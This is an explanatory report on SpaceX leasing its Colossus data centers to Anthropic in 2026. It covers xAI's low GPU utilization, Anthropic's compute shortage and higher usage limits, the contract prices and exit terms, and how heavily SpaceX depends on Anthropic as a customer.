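Business Insider reported in April on a memo by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become president of xAI. Nicolls wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its computers was "embarrassingly low". He planned a significant improvement within two months. The article gave no percentage, but The Information then reported that xAI's model FLOPs utilization had been about 11 percent in recent weeks across roughly 500,000 GPUs, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo.

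Model FLOPs utilization compares the useful arithmetic in a computing job with what the chips could do at their theoretical peak:

utilization = operations per second that the model needs ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Chips can be in use all day and still produce a low result. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data, and calculates at half its peak speed the rest of the time, scores 25 percent. No company gets near 100 percent. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors had trouble exceeding 40 percent, but the researcher still considered 11 percent appallingly low.

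Later articles misreported the number. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* presented it as the share of chips in use, while Tom's Hardware applied it to Colossus 1 and concluded that 89 percent of that cluster's power was being wasted.

The original 11 percent figure suggests that the uniform Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 were also performing badly, so it does not support the idea that Colossus 1 was the main problem. Colossus 2 had about half of xAI's chips and two-thirds of its computing speed. If the 11 percent was an average across all of xAI's chips, weighted by speed, Colossus 2 could not have exceeded about 16 percent, even if Colossus 1 had contributed nothing. Counting only the first cluster at Colossus 2, because the second was new in April, raises that limit to 22 percent.

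Software and management probably account for much of this. Mujtaba blames xAI's software, and Business Insider reports that eight co-founders had left the company since January. Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". The way researchers work also matters. The Information explains that training tends to come in bursts, with lulls while they study the results and decide what to try next. It's unclear whether xAI's average included chips that had no job to run.

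Colossus 1 seems to have used its chips more fully when xAI trained Grok 3 there, at roughly a third of their peak speed. That rate is only loosely comparable with the 11 percent figure, because companies may calculate utilization against different peaks. xAI trained two generations of Grok at the site, the first using only H100s, so Tom's Hardware's headline that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok" is wrong.

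### Did SpaceX need the income, or Grok need the chips?

Renting out Colossus 1 gave SpaceX something to show investors besides AI losses. Mirae Asset estimated that the site could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, about as much as it thought xAI was losing. Its estimate of the loss was low, since the AI segment's operating loss in the first quarter ran at an annual rate of almost $10 billion. SpaceX soon disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month, much more than Mirae had expected, though that also covers capacity at Colossus 2.

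The argument that SpaceX made the deal to help its offering is based on the timing and the accounts, and no source inside the company has confirmed it. The financial figures in the prospectus end on 31 March, so they include no revenue from Anthropic, and investors could see only that it was promised. SpaceX also kept renting out computers after the offering. Saleem (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*, reports a further contract when the company had more than $100 billion in cash. Wanting to improve the prospectus may have hastened the Anthropic deal, but it can't explain the later ones.

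The further contract covers GB300s at Colossus 2, which are among SpaceX's newest chips, so mixed hardware and old network equipment don't explain why SpaceX rented them out. SpaceX evidently saw computing power as something to sell in its own right. In April, before it signed with Anthropic, it had agreed to supply some to the software company Cursor.

Another possibility is that Grok did not have enough users to fill both sites. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.? (2026)* suggests that the model had fallen so far behind its rivals that the spare computing power looked too valuable to use on it. Constantin notes that downloads of Grok fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. But SpaceX's figures show that the number of people using Grok's features each month rose from 89 million in December to 117 million in March, and that paid Grok subscriptions roughly doubled to 1.9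 million. Both trends can be real, because downloads count new installations of the app, while SpaceX also counts people who use Grok inside X. Use was growing, but apparently not fast enough for SpaceX to keep a site of 230,000 GPUs for Grok.

### Which explanations fit together

The Bloomberg report is compatible with the idea that SpaceX had capacity to spare, although Constantin treats it as a refutation. Computers that a company cannot connect to its main training cluster become spare if it has no other use for them, and Ludlow also writes that SpaceX was not making full use of the site. Musk's statement that training had already moved fits both accounts, though he did not mention any technical trouble.

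The Bloomberg report does conflict with another of SpaceX's claims. The prospectus describes SpaceX as the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning that all the chips can work on a single job, but its figure of about one gigawatt combines Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If engineers could not join the sites, SpaceX had no single cluster of that size when it signed with Anthropic. Colossus 2 had about 490 megawatts in April, and Epoch's estimate for it rose to 946 megawatts only in mid-June.

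The technical trouble best explains why SpaceX gave up this particular site. But SpaceX could have run Grok there for its own users, since inference would have worked as well for SpaceX as for Anthropic. The company's need for money and the limited demand for Grok are more convincing explanations for why it rented the building out instead. SpaceX still wanted computing power, since it was spending billions of dollars on new chips while renting out chips less than two years old. It preferred Blackwell chips in one cluster and had found a customer willing to pay for the rest.

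Both Musk and the prospectus confirm that training moved to Colossus 2, so this is the best-supported part of the account. The report of network trouble comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, although the chip counts make it plausible. It is unclear how much the approaching stock offering influenced the decision. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company had not given up on Grok, and Musk said of Colossus 1, "If compute gets super tight I said we might need it back."

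## Anthropic takes all of the capacity, May 2026

By the spring of 2026, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity. The company had signed contracts for many times the computing power of Colossus 1, but most of it was months or years away. Colossus 1 was already running, and on 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity.

### Demand outgrows the plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that day that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for 10 times. He blamed the gap for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

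Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in three months, a pace that would multiply it 80-fold in a year. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 20 April, when it announced a larger contract with Amazon, Anthropic put the figure at more than $30 billion. At the planned rate, it would have reached only $16 billion by the end of March. If usage grew in step with revenue, customers then wanted about 1.7 times as much computing as Anthropic had planned to supply.

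Businesses and software developers accounted for part of the growth. Many of them use Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs, and one programming task can take far more computing than a chat. Consumer use also rose sharply, and Anthropic acknowledged that this had "impacted reliability and performance" for free and paying users, especially at peak hours.

Anthropic responded by rationing usage. Claude subscribers have a usage limit for any five-hour period, and Anthropic made the same work count for more of that limit between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, explains that the aim was to move work into quieter hours, but that this has a limited effect when demand is growing this fast. *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (Axios,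 2026) also mentions "aggressive rate caps" and a shift towards charging customers for what they use.

OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, said in April that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing power, GeekWire reported. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but Amodei's numbers show that Anthropic did plan for too little growth, though preparing for a tenfold increase in a year was not timid.

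Anthropic's other contracts were large but slow. In its May announcement and the April one about Amazon, the company described them as follows:

| Supplier | Size | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | a "meaningful" amount by about 20 July 2026, nearly 1 GW by the end of the year |
| Google and the chip designer Broadcom | 5 GW | from 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity in Microsoft's cloud | no date |
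| Fluidstack, a data center developer | $50 billion | no date |
| SpaceX, for Colossus 1 | more than 300 MW | "within the month" |

Anthropic called the Google and Broadcom contract its "most significant compute commitment to date", but it could not reduce users' wait times in May because such contracts pay largely for chips and buildings that do not exist yet. SpaceX offered only about a third of the capacity that Amazon was due to add by December, but the chips at Colossus 1 already had power, cooling and a network.

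### The announcement of 6 May

The companies signed the agreement on 3 May, three days before they announced it, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* in the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product, presented the agreement at a conference in San Francisco. Anthropic wrote that it would use "all of the compute capacity" at the site, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceXAI listed the same three kinds of chip that xAI had installed and said the capacity would benefit subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, the two paid plans for individuals.

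Neither company gave a price or a duration, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the terms were undisclosed. SpaceX's prospectus made them public two weeks later.

Both announcements also mention data centers in space. Anthropic "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX to develop several gigawatts of computing capacity on solar-powered satellites, but did not commit to buy any. SpaceXAI argued that AI is outgrowing the power, land and cooling available on Earth, but its promise of orbital capacity was conditional on solving the engineering problems. SpaceX told investors that it expected to start launching the satellites as early as 2028, too late to help with the 2026 shortage. Anthropic's expression of interest probably helped SpaceX more than Anthropic, because SpaceX was about to ask investors to pay for the satellites and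 could now name an interested customer.

### Which limits went up

Anthropic raised three sets of limits on 6 May:

- It doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for the Pro, Max and Team plans, and for Enterprise plans priced per user.
- It stopped reducing the Claude Code limits of Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours.
- It raised the limits for Claude Opus, its family of large models, on the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

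The API limits apply per minute and count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic sorts its API customers into tiers. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* gives the old and new figures:

| Tier | Input tokens per minute | Increase | Output tokens per minute | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 → 500,000 | 16.7 times | 8,000 → 80,000 | 10 times |
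| 2 | 450,000 → 2,000,000 | 4.4 times | 90,000 → 200,000 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 800,000 → 5,000,000 | 6.3 times | 160,000 → 400,000 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2,000,000 → 10,000,000 | 5 times | 400,000 → 800,000 | 2 times |

The smallest customers gained the most. In the other tiers, Anthropic raised the input limits much more than the output limits. A model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time, so output takes more computing per token. These multiples don't show how much capacity Anthropic gained, because many customers never reach their limits.

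The list leaves out users of the free plan, although Anthropic had named them in April among those affected by the strain.

Subscribers got the higher limits before Anthropic had most of the new chips. The Decoder reports that Claude Code's limits would double within a month, but Anthropic wrote that all three changes were "effective today". If the companies signed on 3 May, Anthropic had three days to start using the site before the announcement. Anthropic also credited its "other recent compute deals" for the increase. It most likely supported the higher limits in the first weeks with computers it already had, and could do so because it knew that more were coming.

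### How the handover worked

The companies have published very little about the handover. SpaceX told investors that the capacity comes with general-purpose processors, fast networks and exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes), so Anthropic was getting a complete computer system and did not have to equip a building. SpaceX probably runs the power and cooling and replaces broken parts, while Anthropic installs its own software, but neither company has confirmed this.

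What Anthropic had to install or adapt is also not public. It was already running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it had software for the Nvidia hardware at Colossus 1. The remaining work would have included copying its models to the site, grouping the chips by type, and connecting the site to the system that distributes users' requests. SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers would hardly have mattered for inference.

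The capacity arrived in stages, "ramping in May and June 2026" at a reduced fee, according to SpaceX's prospectus. That schedule also covers Colossus 2, so it doesn't show when Anthropic had all of Colossus 1. Neither company has said when computers in Memphis began serving Claude users, and the 1 June start in Epoch AI's timeline is an assumption.

Several statements suggest that the capacity was mainly for inference. Amodei said on stage that the purpose was to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that the site would process subscribers' requests. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* says the capacity would go "primarily" towards inference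 when discussing a post by Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. Brown does not use that word in the part of his post that the press quoted, where he thanks Musk's team for helping to find "good homes for the Claudes".

The word "primarily" allows for other work. Subscriber demand peaks for about six hours a day, so Anthropic could use some of the chips for research or training in the quieter hours. Reinforcement learning would suit the site well because much of it is inference.

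### Protecting Claude on a competitor's machines

Anthropic had to trust a competitor with its models' weights (their trained parameters) and its users' text. SpaceX's GPUs in Memphis must hold a model's weights in memory and process the user's text to answer a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

How Anthropic protects its weights and its users' conversations at Colossus 1 is not public, and neither company's announcement mentions it. SpaceX's prospectus says the customer keeps "ownership and intellectual property rights" in its content, models and related data. That clause would give Anthropic a strong legal claim if SpaceX copied any of these, but it doesn't prevent copying.

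Anthropic could use the "confidential computing" mode on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which is meant to stop whoever runs a server from reading the data being processed on it. It could also control the software on the machines and restrict SpaceX's staff to the physical equipment. Whether it does either in Memphis is unknown.

Anthropic already depended on a competitor, running Claude on Google's chips while Google developed Gemini. But Google has sold cloud services for many years and has had time to build security procedures that customers can examine. SpaceX was new to the business, having agreed to supply Cursor only in April. Anthropic was a far larger customer than Cursor and had more to lose from a leak.

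### Musk's change of mind

In February 2026, three months before the deal, Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" on X after the company announced a $380 billion valuation. Morningstar quotes him as describing its AI as "misanthropic and evil".

On 6 May Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior members of Anthropic's staff to learn how they make sure that Claude is "good for humanity", and that he was impressed. He called the people he met "highly competent" and wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch*. He expected Claude to turn out well as long as Anthropic's staff kept examining themselves critically.

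If the companies signed on Sunday, 3 May, they did so at the end of the week of Musk's visits. Lawyers and engineers had probably begun work on such a large contract earlier, in which case Musk's meetings were a final approval rather than the start of negotiations. Musk did not say what Anthropic had shown him about Claude's safety, so outsiders can't judge how much it should have reassured him.

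Musk had other reasons to agree. SpaceX could use the income, and he was fighting a lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded and which was Anthropic's main rival. The technology analyst Ben Pouladian wrote on X, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". The feud may have made the deal more appealing to Musk, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX also rented computing power to Google in June. Musk compared the arrangement to how SpaceX launches competitors' satellites at fair prices.

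Musk added the condition that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX's summary of the contracts for investors does not include this condition. According to the summary, either side can end the contracts on notice without giving a reason, so Musk could act on his threat even if the condition is not in the contracts.

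### How others reacted

SpaceX was keeping Colossus 2 for its own models, so Willison said many people were wrong when they first took the deal to mean that xAI was giving up on Grok. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok's user base "never grew into" the capacity of Colossus 1. Alderson compared xAI to a real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and earns its income from rent. He thought Anthropic had been in "a serious bind" and that SpaceX had a real advantage in building data centers, even if the coming stock offering also played a part.

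Critics of Anthropic's choice of partner mostly cited the site's pollution record, but The Decoder also saw a political contradiction. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would add capacity in democratic countries with a secure supply chain. The Decoder contrasted this with Musk's political views, which it said people increasingly consider authoritarian. However, Anthropic was describing how it chooses countries for its international expansion, and Memphis meets that standard regardless of who owns the data center. The objection is fairer as a criticism of how much Anthropic now depends on Musk personally.

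### The extension to Colossus 2

SpaceX initially kept all of Colossus 2, but on 20 May, two weeks after the announcement, Brown wrote that Anthropic was expanding the partnership and would be "scaling up on GB200 capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June", as quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. In its prospectus, published the same day, SpaceX disclosed agreements with Anthropic that covered both sites.

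It is unclear when the companies agreed on the extension. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calls it an "expanded deal", which fits Brown's wording. But Cape Fear Advisors says the deal at the full price of $1.25 billion a month was signed on 3 May, and SpaceX gives the date only as "May 2026". Anthropic may have had a claim to some of Colossus 2 from the start and announced it later.

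An amended version of the prospectus puts the total at about 325,000 GPUs, while the passage Willison quoted from the first version gives no chip count. Subtracting the 220,000 to 230,000 at Colossus 1 leaves 95,000 to 105,000 at Colossus 2. If these are all GB200s, as Brown's post suggests, Anthropic took most of the 110,000 that xAI had installed there in 2025.

At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the extension's GB200s provide 240,000 to 265,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of Colossus 1, so Anthropic almost doubled the computing speed it was getting from SpaceX. Epoch estimated that Colossus 2 had grown to 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-June, which left SpaceX more than three quarters of that site for Grok and other customers. Anthropic had a little under 40 percent of the two sites' combined capacity.

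With the extension, SpaceX was also renting out chips at the site where it trained Grok. Epoch AI (2026) lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 from June.

### Use of the site since June

Anthropic kept buying from SpaceX after July, when the first Amazon capacity was due. Bloomberg and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) both reported that Anthropic was SpaceX's largest customer by October. The companies had also amended their terms by then. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue by November. By then, Musk was warning that renting out computers might be more profitable than developing new AI, and he had told engineers that he could fire them for wasting GPUs.

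Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company buys short-term computing power, at a higher cost, when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The newsletter calls the SpaceX agreements a bridge to the larger contracts and warns that either side could end them before the replacement capacity arrives. The description of a bridge fits what Anthropic said in May, when it needed capacity for subscribers within weeks. It is still not public which Claude models run at Colossus 1 or how heavily they use its chips.

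## The price and exit terms, May to December 2026

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity that includes Colossus 1, under contracts that run into 2029. Only a fraction of that sum is certain, because either company can end the contracts on 90 days' notice after an opening period. Neither company has published the contracts, so outsiders know the terms from summaries that both filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

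### How the disclosed price grew

| Date | Where the terms appeared | Monthly price | Maximum total | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | the companies' announcements | not given | not given | not given |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | no opening period mentioned |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | after three months |
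| 29 September | Reuters, on a confidential Anthropic filing | not reported | $84.5 billion | not reported |
| 26 October | Anthropic's public filing | about $3.1 billion from December | $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 |

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the first price. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while capacity was still coming online. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, The Deep Dive reports. The final prospectus added that the payments covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

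SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee for May and June 2026, so the total can only be given as a range. The 35 months at full price, from July 2026 to May 2029, come to $43.75 billion. Adding May and June 2026 at full price would bring the total to $46.25 billion. Bloomberg's "nearly $45 billion" lies between the two. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026) gives a minimum of $42.5 billion, which equals 34 months at full price and seems to leave out May 2029.

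The $84.5 billion ceiling comes from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September. 龙 points out in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* that this was almost twice the earlier total and that most of the new terms kept the 90-day exit. Four weeks later, the public version gave $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October.

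The ceiling rose by $36 billion between the two versions. Spread over the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029, the increase comes to $1.2 billion a month, nearly the price of the whole June package. The companies may have agreed on a large addition in October, or the draft may already have been out of date when Reuters saw it.

The October figures don't quite fit an end date of May 2029. Thirty months at $3.1 billion cost $93 billion, which leaves $27.5 billion for the seven months before December 2026, but those months would have cost only $21.7 billion even at the full price. Either the contracts now run past May 2029, or Anthropic does not expect to spend the maximum. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the money would run out between late July and early December 2029. Anthropic's filing gives the end of the terms only as "into 2029".

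### A 180-day lease with prices set until 2029

Gizmodo reports that a week after the first filing, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", though he added that it might do so. He described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting widespread accounts of a three-year deal. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted that SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease.

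The two descriptions are consistent once the three-month opening period, which SpaceX disclosed in its final prospectus, is included. If the companies signed on 3 May, either could give notice from about 3 August, and the contract could end 90 days later, on about 1 November, 182 days after signing. Musk's 180 days are therefore the shortest time the contract could last, and May 2029 is the last month for which it sets a price. In between, the contract continues without renewal until either company gives notice.

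Musk somewhat loosely described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter". Taken literally, this means neither party could give notice during the first 180 days, so the contract would last at least 270 days. The prospectus is more reliable because SpaceX is legally responsible for what it tells investors there.

Under the June terms, the most Anthropic had to pay before it could leave was six months at the full price, or $7.5 billion, minus the discount for May and June. That is about a sixth of the $45 billion in the headlines, which is what SpaceX would receive if neither side used its right to leave.

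Musk also wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". He added that if SpaceX needed the capacity back during a shortage, it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". Anthropic had not commented when The Standard's report appeared. Musk's account is plausible, since Anthropic was short of capacity and had little reason to ask for an early exit. The account also suited SpaceX, which was about to tell the SEC how little the contracts bound it.

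### How the first exit moved into 2027

Under the June terms, either company could have given notice from early August. There is no record that either did, and they instead extended their commitment. Anthropic's October filing refers to "initial non-cancelable periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027", with 90 days' written notice possible afterwards. The first opportunity to give notice is therefore about five months later for one agreement and seven months later for the other.

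Anthropic named only the months, but the earliest end dates can be narrowed down:

| | First agreement | Second agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable period ends | 1 to 31 January 2027 | 1 to 31 March 2027 |
| Contract can end 90 days later | 1 April to 1 May 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |

It is not public which of the two agreements covers Colossus 1, or whether both do, so the site is committed to Anthropic until at least April 2027 and possibly until the end of June. After that, either party could end the lease at any time with three months' notice.

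Under these dates, 10 to 18 percent of the $120.5 billion maximum is firm. From December 2026, Anthropic must pay for four to seven months at a total rate of up to $3.1 billion a month. That comes to between $12.4 billion and $21.7 billion, depending on how the price is split between the agreements and on the exact days.

Neither company has explained the change, but both had reasons to accept a longer opening period. SpaceX was filling Colossus 2 with new chips and could now count on several more months of income from them. Anthropic needed the capacity until other suppliers began to deliver on its larger contracts, in many cases in 2027.

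### The price per GPU-hour

Cloud companies usually quote the price of one GPU for one hour. An average month has 730 hours, so the June terms work out as follows:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

The price covers the rest of the computer system as well as the chips. Anthropic pays a fixed monthly fee, so it also pays for hours when chips are idle. If the chips were busy 70 percent of the time, each hour of chip use would cost about $7.50.

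This price is high by the standards of 2025, when Epoch AI assumed about $2 an hour for an H100 in valuing Grok 4's training run. Part of the difference is that about two-fifths of the 325,000 chips are Blackwells, which are faster. By Epoch's conversion rate, the chips together provide about 520,000 H100-equivalents, at about $3.30 an hour each. Anthropic still pays some 65 percent more than the 2025 rate.

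A better comparison for 2026 is Google's contract with SpaceX, which Cape Fear Advisors put at $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU-hour. That is more than twice what Anthropic pays, though part of the difference is probably due to hardware. If Google's chips are all Blackwells, it pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, still over a third more than Anthropic. Anthropic may have got a lower price because it signed first and took older, mixed chips that SpaceX had found awkward to use. The two contracts suggest that Anthropic's June terms were not unusually expensive for capacity available immediately, although two prices from one seller are too few to establish a market average.

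Anthropic pays extra for speed and flexibility. In its amended filing of 2 November, it disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter. That computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts, according to the passage quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of the amendment. The passage does not name the suppliers.

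We can't calculate an hourly price for the larger October package because Anthropic did not disclose how many chips it includes. The monthly bill rises by $1.85 billion compared with June, which would pay for about 480,000 more GPUs at the June price per chip, or about 220,000 at Google's price. The lower figure is more likely if the additional chips are new Blackwells, because SpaceX could rent those to others at Google's price.

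### What Colossus 1 earns on its own

The price Anthropic pays for Colossus 1 alone is not public. The first price on file also covered part of Colossus 2, according to Verdict, and the October figures cover even more capacity.

Mirae Asset's early estimate of $5 billion to $6 billion a year was a bank's guess, made without the contract. Whether it was too low depends on how one divides the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay for both sites:

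| Way of dividing the $1.25 billion | Colossus 1 per year | Per GPU-hour at Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same price for every GPU | $10.2 to $10.6 billion | $5.27 |
| Same price for every H100-equivalent | $7.3 to $8.0 billion | $3.78 to $3.98 |
| Colossus 2 chips at Google's price, Colossus 1 gets the rest | $4.5 to $5.5 billion | $2.32 to $2.71 |

The ranges reflect the two published chip counts for Colossus 1. The first method overstates the site's share, since no customer would pay as much for an H100 as for a chip two and a half times as fast. The third gives almost exactly the lower end of Mirae's range, and an hourly price a little above the 2025 rate for an H100. But it prices Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 at a rate that Google agreed to later, for chips that may be newer. A reasonable estimate for Colossus 1 under the June terms is $5 billion to $8 billion a year.

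Within a few years, even the lowest of these figures would repay much of the site's construction cost, which Epoch AI put at $12.9 billion. SpaceX also has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs from this income.

### SpaceX's letter to the SEC

On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic contracts as exhibits, which would have made them public. US rules generally don't require companies to file contracts signed in the ordinary course of business. One exception is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that this exception did not apply, and Cape Fear Advisors quote their two arguments.

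The first was that losing Anthropic would do little harm, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" during a shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. The second was that either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX called this right "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement" and said it had negotiated for the clause partly to keep its flexibility.

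Later events partly support the first argument. Google's contract became public four days after the letter, and the start-up Reflection AI also became a customer. But demand for the newest chips doesn't prove that SpaceX could rent out an older, mixed site as easily or at the same price. Using the site for SpaceX's own models is also harder than the letter implies, because it has reportedly been difficult to connect to the other sites. Serving Grok's users there would replace Anthropic's payments only if Grok had far more paying customers.

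The second argument is weaker, because a right to leave at short notice makes the income insecure without showing that SpaceX could do without it. A company that gets a third of its revenue from one customer is more exposed if that customer can leave in three months than if the customer is committed for ten years. The argument may still be a sound reading of the SEC's rule, but it gives investors little reassurance.

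The facts behind the letter have also changed, as neither side can now give notice before January 2027 and Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue has grown quickly. SpaceX's August report to investors says only that customers can give notice after an initial period that is generally "a number of months", which fits both the June terms and the longer ones. As of the end of October, SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since the June prospectus.

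### How much SpaceX depends on one customer

SpaceX's biggest customer, which it reports as "Customer B", accounted for 19.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 percent in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, so Customer B paid about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic.

The numbers support Bloomberg's report. Customer B's payments averaged $1.68 billion a month, which is between Anthropic's June and December prices, as expected while new capacity was arriving. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter also nearly equals Customer B's payments. Neither company has confirmed in its filings that Customer B is Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's short-term computing may come from elsewhere, but it is hard to imagine another customer of this size.

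SpaceX will depend more on Anthropic in 2027, although it had told the SEC that it could easily make up for losing Anthropic as a customer. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If Google also pays its full price and the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays at its third-quarter level of about $9.5 billion, Anthropic would supply about 43 percent of SpaceX's quarterly revenue.

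Musk has presented the business to investors as extremely profitable, saying at an investment conference on 6 November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of annual revenue from a $35 billion investment, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The revenue figure is realistic if both contracts run at the full price, since Anthropic and Google would together pay about $48 billion a year. But both customers can leave in 2027, so SpaceX can't count on several years of that revenue.

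### What each side risks

Anthropic's main risk is losing computing power it needs to serve customers, and ninety days is a short time to replace it. Even xAI needed 122 days for its first 100,000 GPUs, and Anthropic would be looking for several times as many chips during a shortage. It would probably have to ration Claude again, as it did in the spring.

On a podcast released on 8 November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that SpaceX could exploit this by giving notice when computing power was scarce and then offering Anthropic the same capacity at two or three times the price. He said Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centers and slow construction. In Texas, for example, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centers.

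Anthropic's ability to pay limits this threat. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If SpaceX doubled the December price, Anthropic would owe it $6.2 billion a month, more than its entire monthly revenue in that quarter. Anthropic's revenue is growing, so it might afford that price later, but a threefold increase would probably make it leave or keep only part of the capacity. A smaller increase is therefore a more realistic danger. SpaceX also could not act on this threat before January.

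Musk answered that the clause works both ways. If computing power became plentiful and cheap, he wrote, SpaceX's income would fall too, and neither side should complain. The contract does let Anthropic give notice when prices fall and rent the same computing power for less elsewhere, or seek a discount by threatening to leave.

SpaceX would then have to find new customers for a very large number of chips just after prices had dropped. Colossus 1 would probably be the hardest part to rent out again. By April 2027 its first H100s will be almost three years old, and rivals will offer chips several times as fast. SpaceX could lower the price, use the site for Grok, or replace the chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling.

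The price is also a burden for Anthropic even if nothing goes wrong. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 77 percent in the third quarter, to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose by 47 percent. It spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. At the December price, Anthropic will pay SpaceX almost as much each quarter as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter.

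Anthropic therefore has good reason to leave as soon as it can do without the capacity. It told investors that it intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would end SpaceX's contracts first, since they cost more per month than the average for any other supplier Anthropic names and are the only ones that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

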